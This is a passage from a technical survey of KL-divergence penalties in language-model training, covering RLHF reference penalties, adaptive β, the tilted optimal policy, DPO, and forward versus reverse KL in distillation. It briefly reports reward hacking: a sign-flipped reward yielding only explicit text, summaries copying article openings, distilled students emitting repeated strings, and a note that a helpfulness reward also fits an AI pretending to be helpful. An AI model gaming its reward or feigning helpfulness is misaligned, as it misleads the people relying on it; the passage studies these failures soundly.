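Ziegler and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 124 million parameters, on the review classifier's score to study how much reward a policy can earn at a given KL divergence. Policies that moved further from the reference model earned more reward and wrote less natural text. Because this reward was a known function, the researchers could also estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence by reweighting a large number of samples from the reference model. After two million continuations, the trained policies were well below that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Two policies at the same KL divergence can therefore differ considerably in reward. The estimate was impractical at large divergences because the number of samples it needs grows roughly as e to the power of the KL divergence, reaching about 22,000 per prompt at 10 nats.

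In one training run, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, and according to Ziegler and colleagues the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The output was still fluent, although a reversed penalty would have rewarded the policy for moving away from the reference model and should have produced gibberish. The most likely explanation is that the bug reversed the whole modified reward and, separately, the KL term inside it, so that the two reversals of the KL term cancelled out and the policy minimised the reward model's score under a normal penalty. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

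The penalty thus kept the text fluent while the reward pushed it towards the worst content available. This shift can require only a modest divergence. If one in 10,000 of the reference model's continuations were explicit, a policy could write only those with a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for the sentiment task.

The effect was milder when the researchers trained the model to summarise news articles. The reference model began 10% of its summaries by copying the article's first three words, and the tuned model did so in 78%. Labelers liked the copied summaries, and the researchers suspected this was partly because copying is quick to check. As with the carbon atoms, the penalty did little to limit a habit the reference model already had.

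### Holding the divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. This can happen because β sets only how heavily divergence is penalized. In theory one policy is optimal for each β, but training stops short of it, and the objective is nearly flat around the optimum. Suppose the best reward available at a divergence of K nats is √(2K), as it would be if rewards under the reference model were normally distributed with variance 1. At β = 0.25 the objective √(2K) − 0.25K peaks at 8 nats with a value of 2.00, and it is still 1.91 at 5 nats and 1.90 at 12 nats. Any run that ends in that range is within about 5% of the maximum, so random variation in training can easily determine where it ends.

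Comparing such runs is difficult, since one may have a higher reward only because it moved further. For the style tasks the researchers therefore fixed a target, 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, and let a controller adjust β:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1·e_t)

If the KL is twice its target, the relative error is 1, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β grows by 2%. Starting from 0.100, β is 0.102 after one step, 0.104 after two, 0.110 after five and 0.122 after ten. If the KL stayed that high, β would double after 35 steps, whereas PPO's adaptive penalty would double its coefficient in one. The controller is still quick enough, because at one adjustment per batch, 35 steps are less than 2% of a run on the style tasks.

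Because of the clip, even a KL of ten times the target raises β by only 2%, so one extreme measurement cannot disrupt the run. Once the KL is within 20% of the target, the corrections shrink as it gets closer. A KL that is 10% too high raises β by 1%, and β stops changing only when the KL equals the target.

Only some of these experiments set β with a feedback controller, though Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes β as having begun as one. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used fixed values of 0.1 and 0.03, and fixed values became the norm. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set β to 0.05 for models that summarised Reddit posts, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. It kept two of the penalty's three purposes, which were to provide an entropy bonus and to preserve the validity of the reward model. The third, coherence,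 no longer depended on the penalty alone, because labelers compared the overall quality of summaries.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same formula with β = 0.02 to train InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models with up to 175 billion parameters. They added the penalty to limit overoptimization of the reward model, which depends on how far a run diverges from the reference model. Even with the penalty, early runs lost accuracy on public reading-comprehension benchmarks, and the researchers reduced the drop by mixing in gradients from the original pretraining data.

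These values of β are hard to compare because β is measured in reward per nat, so it depends on the reward's scale. At β = 0.05, one extra point of reward offsets 20 nats of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have variance 1 under the reference model, while Stiennon and colleagues only shifted theirs so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The best β may also depend on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models benefited from lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325, but runs with smaller reward models did not. That would make sense if the larger reward models remained accurate further from the reference model.

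### Total distance and step size

Although the reference penalty resembles a trust region, and Zhao calls it a "trust-region penalty", it measures the policy's total divergence from the reference model rather than the divergence of each update. Suppose the reference model opens 0.67% of its replies with a greeting, and each update raises the odds of a greeting by about 10%. After 100 updates, the policy greets the user in 99.3% of replies. No update has a KL divergence above 0.00125 nats, an eighth of TRPO's limit of 0.01, and the divergences of all 100 updates add up to only 0.05 nats. The reverse KL from the reference model is 4.9 nats, about a hundred times that sum. The KL divergence of a small step grows with the square of its size, so when a large change is split into many small steps, their divergences add up to much less than the divergence of the whole change.

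Conversely, an update can stay within the reference budget and still violate a trust region. A policy that goes from greeting 20% of users to greeting 80% in one update has moved by 0.83 nats. If it started at the reference model, this is a small part of a 10-nat budget but 83 times TRPO's limit, and samples from the old policy are a poor guide to so large a change. In the extreme case, a policy that has drifted far from the reference model could return to it in one update, which would reduce the reference penalty to zero but violate any reasonable trust region.

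A reference penalty with fixed β does not strictly limit divergence, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence. Keeping the divergence within a set limit requires a controller or a stopping rule.

Ouyang and colleagues used both the penalty and PPO's clipping, set at 0.2, because the two constraints address different failures. One is a weak substitute for the other. Lambert describes TMax, a 2026 project that trained agents to work in a computer terminal over many turns. Training was prone to collapse, mainly because the policy drifted from the policy that generated its samples. A small reference penalty made the collapses less severe, but it also lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero.

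## The policy that a KL penalty selects

For each value of β, exactly one policy maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. Its formula shows how the reward changes the reference model's probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The tilted distribution

Fix a prompt x, and suppose the policy can give the possible responses any probabilities that sum to 1. The quantity to maximise is

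J(π) = Σ π(y|x)·r(x, y) − β·Σ π(y|x)·ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the condition on the sum. Subtract λ·(Σ π(y|x) − 1) from J and set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero:

r(x, y) − β·ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β − λ = 0

The first two terms are the modified reward that Ziegler and colleagues gave to PPO. Since β and λ do not depend on the response, every response must have the same modified reward at the optimum. Otherwise the policy could raise J by moving a little probability from a response with a lower modified reward to one with a higher one. Solving for π(y|x) gives

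π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x, y)/β )

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) calls this the tilted distribution. The distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the results sum to 1. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect, because the extra factor also appears in Z(x) and cancels.

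The formula can also be solved for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β·ln( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·ln Z(x). Putting this into J gives

J(π) = β·ln Z(x) − β·D( π(·|x) || π*(·|x) )

The first term is the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising D(π||π*), the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted distribution. The maximum is unique because this divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Minimising D(π||π*) changes the model by an amount that depends on the rewards and β, whereas minimising the divergence in the penalty, D(π||π_ref), would on its own leave the model unchanged.

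Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, e and e², so the products are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.07. Their sum, Z, is 1.56, and dividing each product by Z gives the third row of this table.

| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Expected reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 |
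| 10 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.012 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.63 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 4.6 |

At β = 1, the best response is still rare, because its low reference probability outweighs its reward. At β = 0.25, it becomes the most common response.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so a large β in those papers permits a large change to the policy.

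### A penalty and a limit are two forms of one problem

A developer could replace the penalty with a hard limit of K nats on the divergence and maximise expected reward within that limit. The same policies solve both problems. Suppose the tilted distribution for some β has a divergence of K. Any other policy within the limit has a penalty no larger than this one's, so if its expected reward were higher, its J would be higher too. That is impossible because the tilted distribution maximises J. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) starts from the hard limit and identifies β as its Lagrange multiplier.

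Zhao describes β as the price of moving away from the reference model, and a short calculation makes this exact. When 1/β rises by a small amount d, the expected reward of the tilted distribution rises by V·d, where V is the variance of the reward under that distribution, and the divergence rises by V·d/β. At the margin, each additional nat of divergence therefore adds β units of expected reward. In the table, going from β = 1 to β = 0.25 adds 1.03 units of reward for 2.5 nats, or 0.41 per nat, which lies between the two values of β.

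Raising the KL limit lowers the corresponding penalty coefficient, which in the example reaches zero at a limit of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At that limit the policy always gives the best response, so raising the limit further changes nothing.

A KL limit can apply to each prompt separately or to the average over prompts. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) gives each prompt its own limit, and each limit has its own β. A limit on the average has one β for all prompts, as the usual penalty does, and allows more divergence on prompts whose rewards vary more. When divergences are small, a prompt whose rewards have twice the standard deviation of another's has about four times the divergence.

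### Very large and very small β

As β grows, the multipliers approach 1 and the tilted distribution approaches the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the distribution concentrates on the responses with the highest reward among those the reference model can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative probabilities under the reference model.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as β approaches 0, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, the filtered distribution solves it every time, and its reverse KL from the reference model is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6 nats. This is the smallest reverse KL of any policy that always answers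 correctly.

Setting β to exactly zero removes the reference model from the objective, so every mixture of correct answers scores equally well. If the reference model uses two valid proofs in a 60:40 ratio, the optimal policy keeps that ratio as β approaches zero, but at β = 0 a policy that uses only one proof scores as well as one that keeps the ratio.

A response with zero reference probability stays at zero for every positive β, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. A very small reference probability has a similar effect. If a response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and a reward one unit higher than all others, then at β = 0.05 the tilt multiplies its odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, but its probability is still only about 5 × 10⁻³². β would have to fall to about 0.011 for the response to become as likely as all the others combined.

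### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the tilted distribution has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result to give a posterior. The likelihood measures how well each possibility fits the evidence. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

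The correspondence is clearest when the reward is itself the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a reply is inoffensive, and the reward is the logarithm of that estimate. If the reference model is rude in 30% of replies, and the classifier gives 0.01 to rude replies and 0.99 to polite ones, then at β = 1 the posterior share of rude replies is

0.30 × 0.01 / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.4%

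This is the reference model's distribution of replies, conditioned on the reply being inoffensive by the classifier's estimate. At β = 0.5 the likelihoods are squared, as if two independent classifiers had given the same result, and the share of rude replies falls to 0.004%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect of removing the penalty altogether as an "infinite update".

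The values of β used in practice imply very strong updates. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first response. A difference of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer it. At β = 1, an update that treats this difference as evidence multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 2.7. At β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues chose for summarisation, the update multiplies those odds by 485 million, which is equivalent to twenty independent pieces of evidence of the same strength.

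Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to variational inference, a Bayesian method that approximates a posterior too complex to compute by searching a family of simpler distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. In reinforcement learning, the family consists of every policy that the network's parameters can express. At β = 1, with rewards of zero or less, ln Z(x) is the log-probability of the evidence, and training raises J(π), a lower bound on ln Z(x).

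### Is maximising reward alone the wrong objective?

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that reward maximisation without a penalty is the wrong objective for a language model. The optimal policy under that objective puts all probability on the highest-reward response, an outcome they call distribution collapse. Better exploration would only find that response more reliably. A perfect reward would not help either, they argue, because a generative model should produce varied text even when one response is the best.

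They also cite experiments in which maximising reward alone has produced repetitive, less fluent text, in tasks from translation to dialogue. Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution by minimising forward KL and is not reinforcement learning, gave results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They conclude that the penalised version succeeds because it minimises a KL divergence.

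The argument is convincing for stories, where a user who asks twice wants two different ones. It is weaker for a question with a single correct answer, where always giving that answer is fine. In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues concede that translation and summarisation may need only one best output, but they argue that a full distribution conveys the model's uncertainty and that the most probable output is often poor. The first point is sound, but the second is about the most probable output, whereas the collapsed policy produces the one with the highest reward. Where variety matters, a designer could also reward it directly by scoring several responses together.

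The experimental contrast is also less sharp than it used to be. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some recipes with verifiable rewards set β to zero, and they describe models trained by such methods as accurate but less diverse, which is a milder fault than degenerate text. A penalty does not rule out collapse either, since at β = 0.1 the optimum in the table gives 99.9% of its probability to one response.

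A better reason to use the reference model as a prior is that rewards are incomplete. Ziegler and colleagues found that keeping the policy close to the reference model can discourage outputs that the reward fails to penalize, such as gibberish.

### What the optimum leaves open

The Bayesian reading has the practical benefit of separating the choice of a target distribution from the problem of sampling from it. Training is one way to sample from the target. Another is soft best-of-N, which draws many responses from the unchanged reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* analyses this procedure, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used the same weighting on 8,192 responses per prompt to approximate the optimum of KL-penalised training.

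*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents built on models whose parameters are not accessible. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, estimates each attempt's prospects with a small trained model, and periodically drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. In environments for online shopping, science experiments and crafting, it outperformed prompting and, with enough computation, GRPO. The equivalence is less exact for agents than for plain text, because selecting attempts by their reward also selects for luck. For example, if one action always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 2 with equal chance, reweighting complete attempts at β = 0.25 favours the second action by 27 to 1. A KL-penalised policy would favour neither, because it can change how often each action is chosen but not the odds of the second action's rewards.

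Training can stop short of the tilted distribution because the objective is nearly flat around it. In the example of two proofs at 60:40, a policy that uses only the more common proof has a divergence of −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, from the filtered target. If β is 0.01, the policy's objective is only 0.005 below the maximum, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Kruszewski and colleagues note that the reward term dominates the gradient as β shrinks, so training can lose diversity that its target contains.

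Hubinger and colleagues likewise regard the loss of variety in tuned models as a departure from the Bayesian limit, and treat the mathematical result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account did not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilted distribution has this property if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed. If their variance is s², the tilt raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²) nats. This explains the experiments only if the policies reached during training are close to tilted distributions.

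Some algorithms have a different optimum. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) ignored clipping and worked out which policies the original version of GRPO would leave unchanged. These policies differ from the tilted distribution because the gradient of GRPO's penalty corresponds to forward KL, which has a different optimum, and because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Dividing rewards by a number is equivalent to multiplying β by it. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the effective β is half the nominal β. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, the effective β is about a tenth of the nominal β. Vojnovic and Yun recover the tilted distribution when they correct the penalty's gradient and remove the division.

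Even a policy that reached the optimum would be only as good as the reward. Under Bayes' rule, a wrong likelihood gives a wrong posterior, and a small β makes that posterior highly concentrated. It may also be unclear what the reward is evidence for. For example, Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness fits both text by a very helpful AI and text by an AI pretending to be helpful. They suggest asking people for the probability that a response has the desired property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits the update. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model.

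### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), found a way to skip RLHF's separate reward model. The tilted distribution links rewards and policies in both directions, so one can start from a policy and ask which reward would make it optimal. Solving the formula for the reward gave

r(x, y) = β·ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·ln Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference as σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both rewards contain β·ln Z(x), so it cancels in the difference.

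The cancellation is easy to see with reverse KL because Z(x) divides every probability in the optimal policy, and taking the logarithm turns it into the same added term for every response. A different divergence would replace the logarithm with another function of π/π_ref.

Replacing π* with the policy in training, π, gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

loss = −ln σ( β·[ ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

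The loss depends on how much training has changed the log-probabilities of the two responses from their values under the reference model, not on their absolute values. β multiplies the difference between the two changes. If training starts from the reference model, both changes are initially zero, so the implied preference is 50% and the loss is ln 2. Gradient descent then raises the log-probability of y_w relative to that of y_l. The algorithm needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to recorded responses, so it generates no text during training.

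The three-response example confirms that this reaches the same optimum. If the rewards are correct, 73% of raters prefer the response with reward 1 to the response with reward 0. At β = 1, the tilted distribution changes the log-probabilities of these responses by +0.55 and −0.45, respectively. These changes differ by 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, which matches the raters' preference. At β = 0.25, the same 73% requires a difference of 4, so the same comparisons move the policy further.

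In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) describe β as the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts which response a rater prefers. For the classifier to be 95% confident, the log-probability changes of the two responses must differ by 5.9 at β = 0.5 and by 29 at β = 0.1. They also point out that DPO fixes both β and the reference model before training, because its derivation assumes a single tilted distribution as the goal.

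The DPO loss is derived from a KL penalty, but it does not measure the policy's KL divergence. It only compares how the log-probabilities of the two responses in each recorded pair change. A policy can therefore reduce the loss by lowering the log-probability of y_w by 2 and that of y_l by 12, which moves probability to responses that no rater has compared. The derivation also relies on knowing how often raters prefer each response, but a typical dataset contains only one judgment per pair. If y_w wins every recorded comparison, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, and the corresponding optimum gives y_l zero probability however large β is. This is one way DPO can overoptimize.

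## Fitting a model to a target distribution

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty moves a policy towards the tilted distribution, which is defined only by a formula. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation fit the model to more concrete targets, such as a set of good answers or another model. Their loss is the KL divergence between target and model, with no reward term.

### Supervised fine-tuning as forward KL

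Let π_data be the distribution from which the demonstrations come, for example the answers that a group of skilled writers would give to each prompt. The forward KL is

D(π_data||π) = E[ ln π_data(y|x) ] − E[ ln π(y|x) ], with answers y drawn from π_data.

Training cannot change the first term, because the model does not appear in it. That term is the negative of the data's entropy. Entropy is the average of −ln p and measures how spread out a distribution is. The second term, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore the same as minimising forward KL, as Lambert derives in *Lecture 10*.

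Suppose the writers answer a question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. No model can have a loss below the entropy of their answers, 0.67 nats. A model that says "yes" 90% of the time has a loss of 0.98 nats, and the excess of 0.31 nats is its forward KL.

SFT can only minimize forward KL. Its loss is computed from samples of the target distribution and the model's own probabilities, both of which are available. Computing reverse KL would also require the probability that the writers would have produced a text written by the model, which a dataset of demonstrations does not contain.

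### A target with two peaks

The direction matters most when the model cannot match its target. Suppose the target is a distribution over two-word city names, with nearly all its probability on "New York" and "Los Angeles", and the model has to pick each word independently. The model can make one city very likely, but if it makes both likely, it also produces "New Angeles" and "Los York". The table gives the best such model under each direction.

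| Response | Target | Best fit, forward KL | Best fit, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
| New Angeles | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.019 |
| Los York | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.019 |
| Forward KL (nats) | | 0.58 | 2.41 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | | 1.21 | 0.49 |

Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so a model that almost never produces "Los Angeles" incurs a large penalty on 39% of them. The best fit matches how often the target uses each word, but 48% of its output then consists of cities that do not exist. Reverse KL mainly penalises output that the target lacks, here the invented names, so the best fit keeps the larger peak, or mode, and drops the other. Forward KL is therefore usually called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

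Minimizing reverse KL can also lead to the wrong peak. In this example, there is a second, local minimum where the model outputs "Los Angeles" 94% of the time. The divergence there is 0.88 nats, compared with 0.49 at the better minimum, but gradient descent that starts nearby will converge to it. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates the same problem with a bell curve fitted to two well-separated peaks.

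However, reverse KL concentrates on one peak only if the peaks are distinct enough. If the target gave 40% to each real city and 10% to each invented one, both directions would give the same fit, 25% for every response. Reverse KL contains the negative of the model's entropy, so minimising it favours spreading probability out, and this outweighs the penalty for the invented names when the target makes them fairly common. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a bell curve fitted by reverse KL can stretch across two peaks. It proposes giving the entropy term less weight to restore mode-seeking.

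Forward KL has a more predictable effect on entropy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* proves that once training converges, the model's average entropy equals the target's entropy plus the remaining forward KL. The forward fit in the table has an entropy of 1.35 nats, which is the target's 0.77 plus a forward KL of 0.58. That sum is also the SFT loss, so a converged model's entropy should equal its loss on the training data. The paper's measurements on OLMo 2, a family of open models, closely match this prediction. A pretrained model's typical error is therefore to give some probability to text that the data would not contain, rather than to be overconfident about the most likely text.

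### When the model can represent every peak

A real language model picks its second word after seeing the first, so it could reproduce the target in the table exactly, and both divergences would then be zero. In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that the textbook contrast does not apply to language models. They say the contrast assumes continuous distributions and a student with a single peak, whereas a language model can give any set of probabilities to the tokens in its vocabulary. The slopes of both divergences are zero for every token only when model and target agree. In their toy experiments, a model trained on either divergence reached the target within 200 passes over the data, whatever the target's shape.

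The argument is right for a single prompt. But a model uses the same parameters for every context, so improving its predictions in one can make them worse in another. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* demonstrates this with a small network that stores a next-token distribution for each of many contexts. With few contexts, the student matched the teacher under either direction. With more contexts, forward KL made the student's distributions more spread out than the teacher's. Reverse KL usually made them less spread out, but when the task became hard enough, it also made them more spread out. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that students rarely have enough capacity, or train long enough, for the equivalence to hold.

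Wu and colleagues also accept that training is usually too short for the two directions to converge. In their account, forward KL first fits the tokens that the teacher considers likely, and reverse KL first fits the unlikely ones. According to Jung, Yoon and colleagues in *ToDi*, forward KL raises the probability of tokens that the student underestimates and reverse KL lowers the probability of those it overestimates, so the two complement each other. When Wu and colleagues trained a student with 1.1 billion parameters, its average score for overlap with reference answers on three test sets was 25.7 with forward KL, 26.9 with reverse KL and 28.5 with an equal mixture. Their own method, which adapts the mixture at each token, reached 28.9, so most of the gain came from using both directions.

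A large model can keep many peaks under either direction of the KL divergence if it starts close to the target or trains for long enough. The direction still matters when a student model is much smaller than its teacher or starts far from it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually larger. The teacher can assign a probability to any text, including text that the student wrote, so the developer can choose either direction of the KL divergence.

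The simplest method is SFT on the teacher's responses, which minimises forward KL. However, this trains the student only on text the teacher would write. Once deployed, the student continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to contexts absent from its training data, a problem known as exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, the student instead generates the responses and the teacher scores them. With reverse KL, the score for a token is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student, so every token has its own reward.

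*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to do this with language models. It minimised the reverse KL over whole responses by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. With a 13-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 60.7 on one set of instructions, as graded by GPT-4, compared with 51.0 for a student trained on the teacher's responses. The advantage was 5.6 points for a 2.7-billion-parameter student and 1.2 for a 6.7-billion-parameter one. This decline is consistent with reverse KL helping mainly when the student is too small to match its teacher, but MiniLLM also changed the source of the text, so these results cannot separate the two effects.

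The method also needed two additions to train stably. Without a correction for response length, the smallest student's validation score fell from 27.4 to 17.4, and without the teacher's probabilities mixed in when generating text, it fell to 22.3. In both cases the reverse KL still went down during training, because the students had learned to write short, repeated or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. *MiniLLM* reports almost no loss of diversity, but it measured the share of four-word sequences that are distinct, which does not show whether a student gives different answers to the same question. Gu and colleagues argued that one correct answer is enough for many applications.

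In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) separated the two choices in a method called generalized knowledge distillation. One setting determines what fraction of the training text comes from the student, and another selects which divergence is computed at each token. The method treats the sampled text as fixed when computing the gradient, which makes training simpler and more stable than MiniLLM's. Training on the student's own text improved students of 77 to 800 million parameters, on average, 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did for summarisation, 1.7 times as much for translation and 1.9 times as much for arithmetic.

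The best divergence varied by task. Reverse KL was much better than forward KL for following general instructions, forward KL did well on arithmetic, and intermediate divergences were best for translation. For summaries, the choice hardly mattered when the student always picked its most probable token. When it sampled at random, reverse KL gave better but less varied summaries.

### On-policy distillation in 2025 and 2026

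On-policy distillation has since become a regular stage in training reasoning models. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it or a similar method. Its main attraction is that it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 team reports that an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher outputs scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised this score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

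Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced the approach with the reverse KL at each token as the only training signal. A student that scored 60% after SFT on 400,000 prompts reached 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that reaching 70% with further SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, though this relies on extrapolating the SFT curve to two million prompts. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low probability to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the final wrong answer, because that answer followed from the preceding text.

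Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence means that the teacher gives the output high probability. MiniLLM's repeated strings show the limits of this claim. A teacher that would never start repeating itself may still give the next repetition high probability once the student has started. Starting with a capable student probably reduces this risk, and both teams started with SFT. SFT also gives the student some probability of producing the teacher's tokens. Reverse KL is poor at adding that probability because it has little effect on tokens the student rarely produces. *D^2-OPD* (2026) uses forward KL on the student's own text for this reason.

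*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* tested all four combinations of KL direction and text source by distilling Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters into one of 0.6 billion. On mathematics benchmarks, reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.5 points over forward KL, and using text written by the student instead of the teacher raised it by 1.8 points. But with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, reverse KL reduced the student's entropy almost to zero and often made its answers run to the length limit.

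The higher accuracy did not always last. During a later stage of reinforcement learning, one student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on the MATH500 benchmark, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from 40% to 45%. A student with almost no entropy produces few alternatives for further training to select from. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* confirms that the direction of the KL divergence causes the drop in entropy. Training on student-written text raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the direction.

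Reverse KL's advantage in accuracy may depend on the setup. Luong and Chen (2026) found in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* that reverse KL is more accurate at a temperature of 1, but forward KL is more accurate at higher temperatures. Higher temperatures flatten the distributions, which gives less likely tokens more influence on training.

### A model as its own teacher

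In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself, or a slowly updated copy, with extra information in its prompt, so no larger model is needed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) examines a version in which the extra information is a correct answer to the same question, usually one that the student generated earlier.

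They worked out the optimal policy for a teacher that stays fixed at the reference model, with a reference penalty added to the reverse KL:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp( E[ i(y; c) ] / (1 + β) ), with i(y; c) = ln( π_ref(y|x, c) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here c is a demonstration, the expectation is over the demonstrations, and ∝ means that the result must be rescaled to sum to 1. The formula is a tilted distribution with the reward replaced by i(y; c), which measures how much more likely response y becomes when the model has seen demonstration c. A verifiable reward keeps correct answers in the same proportions relative to one another, but i(y; c) is larger for answers that resemble the demonstrations, and most demonstrations show the approach that was already the most common.

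Suppose a model proves a theorem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 40%, and that seeing a proof multiplies the odds of using the same approach by ten. Demonstrations have the same 60:40 mix. With β = 0, the optimal odds of algebra are 1.5 · 10^(0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 2.4, or a 70% share. If the updated model then becomes the teacher and supplies the demonstrations, the share rises to 86% in the second round and 97% in the third.

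Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in four sciences. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt and in at least one of sixteen attempts.

| Model | Method | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
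| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

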